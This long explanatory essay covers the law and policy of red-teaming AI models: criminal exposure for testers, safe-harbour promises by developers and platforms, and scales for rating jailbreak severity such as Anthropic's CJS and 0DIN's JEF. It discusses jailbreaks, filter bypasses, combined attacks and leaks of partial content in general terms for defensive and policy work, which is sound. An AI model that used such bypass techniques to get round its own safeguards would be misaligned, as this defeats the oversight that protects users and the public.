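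The clearest limit on testing concerns other people's data. A researcher who wants to show that a web page can hijack an assistant and steal a user's chats can test the attack on two accounts they set up themselves. Attacking a stranger's account would expose private information and make it much harder to claim that the test was designed to avoid harm. A model can also output names and addresses from its training data, and a European researcher who stores them may have duties under data protection law.

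### When good intentions are no defence

The main US federal offences covering child sexual abuse material require a person to know what they are making or keeping, but they don't require a bad motive. A tester who deliberately makes a model produce such an image knows what it is, so wanting to fix the model is no defence. Lawyers often loosely describe the rules on this material as strict liability, which means that a person can break a law without intending to or knowing it.

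OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that it is illegal to red-team models with child sexual abuse material, even if the material is simulated. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a separate federal law covers obscene computer-generated images of children, even if no real child was involved. In February 2025 a judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing such images at home, but allowed charges of producing and sending them to proceed. Federal law also has a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This defence might protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but not someone who runs a systematic test.

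Developers are in much the same legal position as outside researchers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while criminals don't (*How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but it gives no protection against federal law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for other states to protect good-faith prevention work, but those protections wouldn't cover federal law either. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that in Germany, people other than users may also face criminal consequences when a model generates child sexual abuse material.

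The best solution is to license a few testers, as the British government proposed in November 2025. Its plan would let authorised developers and child-protection groups check whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. A general exception for good faith would be dangerous, because anyone caught with such images could claim to be a researcher. Outsiders without authorisation should stop before generating any images and report their concern.

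Intent matters more in most laws on weapons information. It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to help with a violent crime, or knows that the recipient plans one. A tester who sends a model's answer only to its developer is very unlikely to meet either condition. But under export controls, sending controlled technical data abroad, or sharing it with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory, can require a licence, and the government can impose civil penalties even on someone who didn't know one was needed. Information that is already public is generally exempt, but a tester may not be able to tell whether a model's answer comes from a textbook or is new.

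In Britain, keeping a jailbroken model's answer can be a crime. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even if the collector has no terrorist purpose. It is a defence to have a reasonable excuse, which expressly includes academic research and journalism. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot at home would have to persuade a court that looking for flaws in the model is also a reasonable excuse.

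### Threats, lawsuits and deterred research

Researchers' fear of the law is much better documented than legal action against them. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Academics told the Copyright Office that section 1201 discouraged them from testing models. NTIA found those statements persuasive, but the Copyright Office did not, since nobody could name a project that a researcher had dropped because of section 1201.

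The office did find that bans had hindered some research. The study *Masterkey* tested jailbreaks on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without any reported trouble, but cut back its tests of Baidu's Ernie because repeated attempts led to suspension. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its image generator would reproduce copyrighted film scenes. Southen opened two more accounts and lost those too, without a refund, but finished the project. Midjourney added a warning about legal action to its terms, but there is no evidence that it threatened Southen with a section 1201 claim.

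Companies do go to court in neighbouring disputes:

| Who acted | Against whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri's governor, 2021 | A journalist who found teachers' Social Security numbers in a state web page's code | The governor called for prosecution; the prosecutor declined |
| X, 2023 | A nonprofit that had studied hate speech on the platform | A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 |
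| OpenAI, 2024 | The New York Times, over prompts it used as evidence in a copyright suit | OpenAI accused the paper of hacking in a court filing |
| OpenEvidence, 2025 | A competitor, over its system prompt | Suit under trade secret, anti-hacking and copyright law |
| Google, 2025 | SerpApi, a company that copies search results | A judge dismissed the section 1201 suit in July 2026 |

Google may refile its suit, according to Masnick and Dark Helmet's *dmca 1201* on Techdirt. None of the five cases is between an AI developer and an independent researcher who had reported a jailbreak. OpenEvidence's suit shows that a company will sue over prompts under anti-hacking law, but the defendant was a competitor. The Missouri case is the most worrying for a careful researcher, because the governor called for a prosecution even though the journalist's newspaper had told the state about the flaw and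 held back its story until the state fixed it.

The law may deter researchers even if lawsuits are rare, because a researcher who drops a project out of fear leaves no court record. In a survey of software researchers that NTIA helped to organise in 2015, 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them working with a company to disclose a flaw. In *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024), Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis said companies had often used copyright law to retaliate against security researchers. The same fear probably affects people who look for flaws in AI models, many of whom are hobbyists and students without a lawyer.

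The evidence so far suggests that losing accounts hinders researchers more than legal risk does. Changing the CFAA or section 1201 would not stop developers from closing researchers' accounts. Someone could measure the law's effect separately by asking AI researchers which projects they abandoned in the past year, and whether they did so because of a ban, a legal threat or advice from their university's lawyers.

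### Protection by statute in Europe

Belgium and Portugal have gone further than the United States by writing protection for researchers into law. Belgium did so in 2023 and revised the protection in 2024, and Portugal added an exception to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Under strict conditions, both countries protect researchers who test without permission.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
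|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No fraudulent intent or intent to harm | Only to find flaws the researcher didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them |
| Methods | Nothing beyond what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw | Only what is necessary; no malware, phishing, social engineering, password theft or disruption of the service |
| Reporting | A first notice to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, and a full report within 72 | Immediately, to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority |
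| Publication and data | No publication without the centre's consent | Confidential handling, and deletion within ten days of the fix |
| Money | Covered by the bar on fraudulent intent | No gain beyond normal professional pay |

These conditions suit a software bug better than a jailbreak. A Belgian researcher must send the first notice within 24 hours of the discovery, but if a prompt works once and then fails nine times, it isn't obvious when the researcher has discovered anything. In Portugal, someone could argue that a jailbreak built on a made-up story violates the ban on social engineering. The better reading is that the ban protects people, not chatbots, from deception, but researchers wouldn't want to test that in court.

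Both laws deal with hacking offences. They don't require a developer to restore an account, and they don't excuse the production of abuse images. They also can't bind American courts, which matters to a researcher in Brussels who tests a model on a server in California.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, with no exception for research in the public interest. Security companies have campaigned for such an exception for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards, but his statement gives researchers no defence in court.

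European Union rules mostly put duties on companies. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, as *Policy Pulse* notes. A jailbreak that a researcher has found but no attacker has used doesn't trigger that duty. The act mainly covers products such as devices and installed software, so a chatbot used only through a website may fall outside it. Another directive, NIS2, requires each member state to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability reports and lets people report anonymously. It encourages governments to protect researchers from prosecution but leaves criminal law to them, so a tester who is protected in Belgium may not be protected in a neighbouring country.

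### Who acts in good faith?

The three conditions in the American policy sound clear until someone applies them to a researcher with more than one motive.

A researcher who reports a jailbreak, hears nothing for a week and posts the prompt online doesn't automatically lose the policy's protection, because the policy sets no waiting period. Prosecutors would ask whether the testing was designed to avoid harm and what the findings were for. A prompt that hijacks assistants would be easier to defend on both points than one that unlocks help with weapons. In Belgium the researcher would lose protection by publishing either prompt without the national centre's agreement.

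Asking for money may be normal, since bounty programmes invite researchers to do it. It is also reasonable to ask a company without a bounty programme whether it would consider a reward, if the researcher will hand over the details either way. Refusing to hand them over without payment is much harder to reconcile with research meant primarily to make people safer. Threatening to publish unless the company pays is extortion, which the Justice Department gives as its example of bad-faith research. Portugal's rule is stricter, and its courts may have to decide whether a $50,000 bounty counts as normal professional pay.

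Competitors are the hardest case. An engineer who breaks a rival's model can make the public safer and embarrass the rival with the same report, as Amazon's researchers could have when they tested Fable 5. The policy requires the engineer to access the system "solely" for good-faith testing, but the findings need only serve security "primarily", so some commercial benefit afterwards seems acceptable. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that prosecutors must consider both conduct and intent. Since intent is hard to see, they will usually have to infer it from the engineer's conduct. Testing under one's own name, taking no more than the proof requires and telling the rival promptly all suggest good faith. The conduct that OpenEvidence alleges, which includes using a false identity and copying a system prompt, looks more like espionage.

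## Company promises not to sue or ban researchers

Courts judge a researcher's good faith only after a dispute has begun. A developer can settle much of that question in advance by promising not to act against researchers who follow its rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise, or a law, that protects good-faith researchers from legal action. A technical safe harbour is a promise that they won't lose their accounts because of their testing.

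A legal safe harbour alone doesn't protect a researcher's account, because a company can close the account without going to court. In October 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse", and he lost about $500 in credit. He said he had only used OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer his own Samsung television. He wasn't testing OpenAI's models, and nobody had threatened to sue him. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). His complaint had already caused an uproar online, so the case doesn't show how soon a student without an audience would get an account back.

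A technical safe harbour alone would let the researcher keep testing, but the company could still sue if the results embarrassed it, and a cautious university might not let the work begin.

### What the 2024 proposal asks of each side

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers. Under the promise not to sue, a company would treat the research as authorised under anti-hacking law, give up copyright claims over bypassing its technical protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

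Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it had closed because of good-faith research. It would offer a transparent appeals process, and it couldn't restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return for the company's promise, researchers would test only the systems it had opened to them, avoid harming other users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies. Within those limits, researchers could try to make the model produce anything the company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or misinformation. The promise would cover only civil suits, because a company can't decide whether prosecutors bring criminal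 charges.

Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but each reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues say that removing that clause is the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They are right, because a promise gives researchers very little protection if the company can void it by changing its mind about them. Without the clause, a court could compare the researcher's conduct with the published rules.

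Courts are too slow to help a researcher who loses an account mid-project, so Longpre and colleagues want independent reviewers to share control over who gets access. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys. The developer could then trace any misuse to that organisation, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for academics studying Meta's social media data.

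The other option is to review suspensions afterwards. Researchers would register their topics, dates and affiliations before starting. Before closing an account that a filter had flagged, the company would look for a matching registration. Ideally, an impartial reviewer would hear any appeal within a set time, such as 30 days.

The company would also check whether the account holder belonged to a recognised research institution. Many jailbreak hunters are hobbyists who don't belong to one. A bounty platform could vouch for them based on their past reports, though this wouldn't help someone who has just found their first flaw.

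### How developers' policies compared

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024 and knew of four that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The last column of the table covers a newer promise, in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against certain outside evaluators. The list of signatories comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as of August 2026.

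| Developer | Legal safe harbour, early 2024 | Appeal against a ban, early 2024 | Known suspensions of researchers by March 2024 | Signed the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, and academic research on model safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its sole discretion | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy only, at its sole discretion | None found | None reported | No |
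| Google | None | None found | None reported | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported harmful outputs immediately | None found | None reported | Yes |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes, the most of any company | No |

OpenAI added its promise on academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. This change suggests that public pressure can change these policies quickly.

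The evidence on suspensions is thin because it comes from the experience of Longpre, Kapoor and their colleagues, who withheld most details to protect researchers' anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't count the cases or judge whether each ban was fair. The group also notes that its sample omits people who never started because they feared a ban. The lack of reports about Meta is also weak evidence that it tolerates this research, because researchers could download its Llama models and test them on their own computers without an account that Meta could close.

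Banned researchers can lose money as well as access to a model. The proposal, co-written by Reid Southen, the artist who lost several Midjourney accounts, describes suspensions without refunds, with losses that quickly add up to hundreds of dollars. It also mentions blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, which make it hard to return.

In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Anthropic's bounty rules from mid-2026 keep the clause that Longpre and colleagues most wanted removed, which gives the company "final and sole discretion" over whether researchers acted in good faith. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the rules. This helps careful researchers, but Anthropic still judges the good faith of people whose findings may have embarrassed it.

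Both Anthropic and OpenAI ask people to report jailbreaks through channels outside their security programmes. These invitations are useful, but they don't give researchers permission to look for jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. If one in 10,000 of those bans affected a good-faith researcher, 145 researchers would have been banned in six months. Staff can't review thousands of bans a day carefully, so a researcher needs either a registration that the company can check automatically or an appeal that a person reads.

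### HackerOne's safe harbour, clause by clause

In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It covers more research than the Justice Department's charging policy, which protects only security research. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* authorises good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a study of whether a chatbot discriminates against some tenants would qualify. The conditions on avoiding harm and using the findings are much the same as in the charging policy.

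A company that adopts the statement waives, "on a limited basis", any part of its terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with the research. It also promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against them, the company will, if asked, make it known that the research was in good faith.

The statement lists conduct that the promise may not cover, such as withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competing product. Researchers who are unsure whether the promise covers something should ask first.

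The statement contains no explicit promise about accounts. A researcher could reasonably argue that a company can't ban someone for breaking a rule it has waived. But the statement gives no right to appeal a ban or get an account back, so it is mainly a legal safe harbour.

The promise also applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who sends 500 prompts and finds no flaw may have nothing to report, and it isn't clear that the promise covers those prompts. HackerOne warns in its own guidance that tying protection to submitting a report can create this kind of uncertainty. It also says that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and that it can't remove protection retroactively. Neither principle appears in the statement itself, so researchers would be better protected if companies adopted both in writing.

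HackerOne named no adopters when it launched its AI safe harbour. Companies that join can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, so researchers can check one programme at a time. The platform's older safe harbour for ordinary security research gives a rough idea of how widely companies adopt such promises. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, or 29%, more than three years after its introduction. The AI version will probably spread more slowly, because companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne now turns on the older one by default for new programmes.

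### What the EU Code promises evaluators

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which gives them a stronger reason than goodwill to keep their promises. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Besides the companies in the table, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

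After a model's release, the Code requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, and to its chain of thought if available. They must also offer some evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards, which would let them measure dangerous capabilities without jailbreaking the model. Neither requirement applies if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable. The Code also asks for outside evaluation before release, but a company can skip it if it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

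The Code also covers both kinds of safe harbour. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), which is close to CERT/CC's 45 days and less than half of Project Zero's 90. It can delay longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

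These terms are better than HackerOne's for the people they cover, but they probably cover few. The promise refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means evaluators the company has accepted under its published criteria. A hobbyist with a $20 subscription would struggle to rely on it. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions.

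### Attackers who pose as researchers

The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Developers already have to judge such claims. Tom's Guide reported one case in September 2026 under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The headline alone shows that calling someone a researcher does little to establish whether their work is legitimate.

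Longpre and colleagues reply that a company can judge conduct afterwards. Someone who steals data or never reports a flaw has broken the conditions and loses the protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues against blanket immunity and says researchers should have to show that they met the conditions if there is a dispute. This answers the objection well for lawsuits. A person planning an attack has much more to fear from the police than from a claim over terms of service, so a legal safe harbour gives them almost nothing.

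The reply is weaker for account bans, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open may learn that its owner was lying only after the owner has the answer they wanted. Registration reduces this risk but can't remove it. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and reviewers approve 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the attackers. They would admit about 940 researchers and one attacker. Admitting that attacker is worth it for tests of rude or biased answers, but not for tests that could give the attacker help with pathogens.

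Registration can also distort results, because a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could apply stricter filters to them. The results would then be poor evidence of what ordinary users can do. An independent body could hold the list and reveal a tester's name only after the developer had flagged the account.

Another safeguard is to cap the number of forbidden prompts that a protected account may send. But honest testers also need many attempts, such as the 300 or so it takes to check a repair. If a repaired jailbreak still works 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent, an impostor who makes 300 attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. A cap of 30 would cut that chance to 14%, but honest testers could no longer check the repair.

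However, a company can offer a technical safe harbour without switching off any filters. The model can still refuse requests and the classifiers can still block them, because the company promises only not to close the account. That promise helps a researcher who works under a real name and takes a legal risk by returning after a ban much more than it helps criminals who, like the forum seller Trim, can get new access for a few dollars. The objection therefore justifies vetting researchers in advance for work on weapons, as OpenAI does in its private biology bounty, but it is a poor reason to deny protection to everyone else.

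### Where the promises run out

If a shop adopts HackerOne's safe harbour for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot has the shop's permission but not necessarily the model developer's, because HackerOne's statement covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. The developer could still object, and might suspend the shop's account because the forbidden prompts came through it. OpenAI's safety bounty has a similar gap, because anyone testing connections to outside tools must also obey the terms of the companies that run those tools. The researcher should ask the shop whose model it uses and get the developer's permission as well. The shop could make this easier by getting that permission before it invites anyone to test.

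A company's promise may also fail to protect researchers in other countries. Suppose a hobbyist in Britain tests an American company's model and saves an answer that would be useful to a terrorist. The company can promise not to sue or report the hobbyist, but it can't stop the police from charging them over the saved file. Its permission might help against a charge of unauthorised access, but would help much less against a charge of possessing the information, though it might support a defence of reasonable excuse. Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for American law and leave other countries to future work. A company that invites testers from around the world should at least warn them which kinds of output may be illegal for them to keep.

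The last danger is that the company withdraws its promise. Suppose a researcher tests a model in March, the company pauses its programme in April and the report arrives in May. Under HackerOne's guidance, protection can't be removed retroactively, but the statement itself protects research reported while the programme is active, so the company could argue that the report came too late. Pauses are common, affecting 135 of the 590 programmes pwnkit counted. Once a company has adopted the AI safe harbour, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, so the company can't withdraw it hastily, though it can still do so if it persists.

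Researchers should keep a dated copy of the promise and report early, even if their work is unfinished. A better promise would cover all testing done while it was in force and allow a fixed period afterwards for reports. It would also give researchers notice before closing their accounts, because someone protected from a lawsuit over tests run in March may still need access to repeat them in June.

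## How to judge the severity of a jailbreak

A developer that accepts a researcher's report still has to decide how urgently to act on it, and knowing that the jailbreak works isn't enough to decide that. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If every model has jailbreaks, a developer or government learns very little from hearing that someone has jailbroken one.

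### Why a yes-or-no label fails

Developers know that some of the requests their safeguards block are harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and describes how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
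| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The safety margin consists of the blocked requests in the bottom two rows. A jailbreak that gets only these requests past the classifier yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this minor class.

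A wider margin makes such jailbreaks more common. Suppose a model receives 10,000 security questions, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier blocks 90 harmful questions and 200 harmless ones with a narrow margin, or 99 harmful questions and 2,000 harmless ones with a wide margin. The wide margin protects people better, but it raises the harmless share of blocked questions from 69% to 95%. More users will reword a blocked question until it goes through, so a simple count of jailbreaks will make the more cautious developer look worse.

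A yes-or-no label can also make a model look safer than it is, because an answer that leaks only part of what an attacker needs can be counted as a failed attack. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) ran 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time by a yes-or-no measure, but a four-level measure that included partial leaks showed this was too low.

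### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
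| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

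Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting a language model.

The reviewer adds up the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. For example, it rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

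Adding scores makes sense if each point, on any axis, multiplies the expected harm by the same factor. If that factor is three, a jailbreak with two points for capability gain and three for discoverability has 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times the expected harm of one with no points. Risk works roughly this way, since total harm is the harm per attack times the number of attacks.

Adding the four scores fails when a jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability, because the overall rating should then be zero whatever the other three scores are. In a simplified version where every axis runs from 0 to 4, a famous prompt that produces only tutorial material could score 0 + 4 + 4 + 4, or 12 out of 16. Anthropic avoids this by having the reviewer stop and record CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

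Another rule makes the calculated level a minimum, so reviewers may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. For example, they may raise it when a jailbreak produces an output so severe that the output itself needs a response, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if its finder reports it privately, and receives the maximum score if the finder posts it on X. The score reasonably reflects the risk on the day of the report, but a developer that uses it to set deadlines would fix privately reported jailbreaks more slowly. The developer should also calculate the score the jailbreak would have if it became public, and plan the repair around that.

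### Log4Shell at two dates

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging library used in a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how a jailbreak's score can change over time.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it, the capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker would have had a way into systems whose owners didn't know they needed protection. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time. If the jailbreak worked only for this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, but a reviewer could still raise its severity level because the output was so serious.

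If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The reviewer therefore stops at CJS-0.

The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available for comparison have changed. Log4Shell still has the highest possible score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, because a server that runs the old library is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. CVSS measures the flaw in the server, while CJS measures how much the model helps someone find or use that flaw.

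### Four hard cases

**A weak jailbreak that combines with another.** Suppose one technique gets a forbidden request past a model's first filter, but a second filter blocks the answer. Another technique defeats only the second filter. Neither gives an attacker anything alone, so both score CJS-0 under the stop rule. Anthropic lists combinations with other open findings as a reason to raise a level, but doesn't say whether a reviewer can do this after the stop rule has ended the scoring. Scoring the pair as one jailbreak would be simpler. The developer would have to keep its CJS-0 reports and test new techniques together with the old ones, since two outsiders who each have half of an attack have no way of knowing that the halves fit together.

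Anthropic also allows a higher level for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to fix. This is reasonable, because a flaw that stays open for 90 days exposes people for 30 times as long as one fixed in three days. If each level is five times as serious as the last, that is a difference of about two levels. But a long repair time matters only if the jailbreak does harm. Moussouris thought that fixing the Fable 5 bypass would hurt defenders, and Willison quoted an argument that the prompts were defensive requests. If both are right, the behaviour is nearly harmless and can't be removed without hurting defenders, so its level should stay low.

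The top score for capability gain requires expert-level output or a significant speed-up for experts. The score also falls if only some of the model's answers work and only an expert can tell which. These rules probably underrate jailbreaks that help many unskilled people. Suppose one jailbreak raises the success rate of 200 experts from 50% to 60%, leading to 20 more successful attacks, and another raises the success rate of 100,000 novices from 0.01% to 0.1%, leading to 90 more. Each expert attack may do much more damage, but a reviewer should compare the total damage. High scores for ease and discoverability would partly offset the lower score for capability gain.

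Anthropic wrote its severity scale for cyberattacks, and two of its axes would give misleading results in biology. A jailbreak that works for only one pathogen would score very low on breadth, even though one pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. It would also score low on ease of weaponization if the attacker still needed months of laboratory work, however terrible the result. Capability gain applies better to biology but is harder to measure there, because a reviewer can run an exploit in minutes but can't safely test a recipe for a virus. Biology therefore needs its own scale, with more weight on the worst outcome.

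0DIN, the jailbreak bounty programme, has begun to score such cases with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules for subjects including chemical and biological threats, each of which scores an answer from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains. These scores are useful for comparing answers, but a complete copy of a textbook passage could get a high score without helping anyone who owns the textbook.

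### What CVSS can teach

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10. It has given people a common way to describe severity for nearly two decades, and Anthropic cites it as an example to follow. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that AI developers should adopt a common scale too, but avoid the mistake people made with CVSS of deciding what to fix by the score alone.

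The main CVSS score leaves out whether criminals are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is connected to the internet, and how much its owner depends on it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method called SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

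CJS already partly reflects how likely an attack is, through its ratings for ease of weaponization and discoverability. It accounts much less for where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot may produce an embarrassing answer, while the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers could shut the company down. The developer usually can't see how the model is deployed, so the customer would have to adjust the score. Resilient Cyber expects that most customers won't, as happened with CVSS.

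CNAS has proposed a scale that deals with part of the problem. One of its four axes, depth, records whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. The others are universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Unlike CJS, it isn't limited to cyberattacks.

0DIN's scale gives the opposite answer to CJS on a basic question, which is whether a jailbreak is worse when it affects many models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

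JEF score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3D)

V is the share of tested vendors affected, M is the share of tested models affected, T is how well the technique adapts to different subjects, and D is how dangerous the output is. All four run from 0 to 1. A jailbreak with T and D both at 1 that works on one of five vendors and one of ten models has an overall score of 6.65. If it works on all of them, it scores 10.

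| Scale | What it grades | Result | Effect if other models can produce the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A software flaw | 0 to 10 | None |
| CJS | A cyber jailbreak | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Lowers the score |
| JEF, from 0DIN | A jailbreak technique | 0 to 10 | Raises the score if the same technique works on them |
| Proposal from CNAS | A jailbreak in any field | Ratings on four axes | Lowers the rating for unlocked content |

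Both answers are sensible, but for different purposes. A coordinator such as CERT/CC needs to know how many companies must make a fix, so it should prioritize a jailbreak that works on every company's models. A government deciding whether to restrict one model needs to know what attackers would lose under the restriction.

### The argument over the baseline

The Log4Shell example works because defenders improved along with the tools. Companies patched their servers, and scanners now find servers they missed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an ability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

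An attacker's tools can also improve faster than the defences. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and a jailbreak of each makes an attacker 20% more effective than the best tool already available. No single jailbreak looks alarming, but after five releases the attacker is about 2.5 times as effective as at the start (1.2<sup>5</sup>). If the companies release equally capable models at the same time, each can report a capability gain of zero because the others' models offer the same capabilities.

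The same baseline affects what a developer blocks. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, more of this work counts as low-risk, and a developer that follows this policy will loosen its safeguards.

If a reviewer counts what Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro can do once jailbroken as an existing tool, one company's poor safeguards make jailbreaks of other companies' models seem less severe. But leaving those models out would be unrealistic, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that jailbreaking them cost under $300 each, which won't stop a serious criminal.

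The baseline should at least exclude anything an attacker can do only with the jailbreak under review, so the comparison should be with what attackers could do just before someone found it. Otherwise, a new technique that worked on every leading model could score zero on each, since the attacker could have used it on another model instead.

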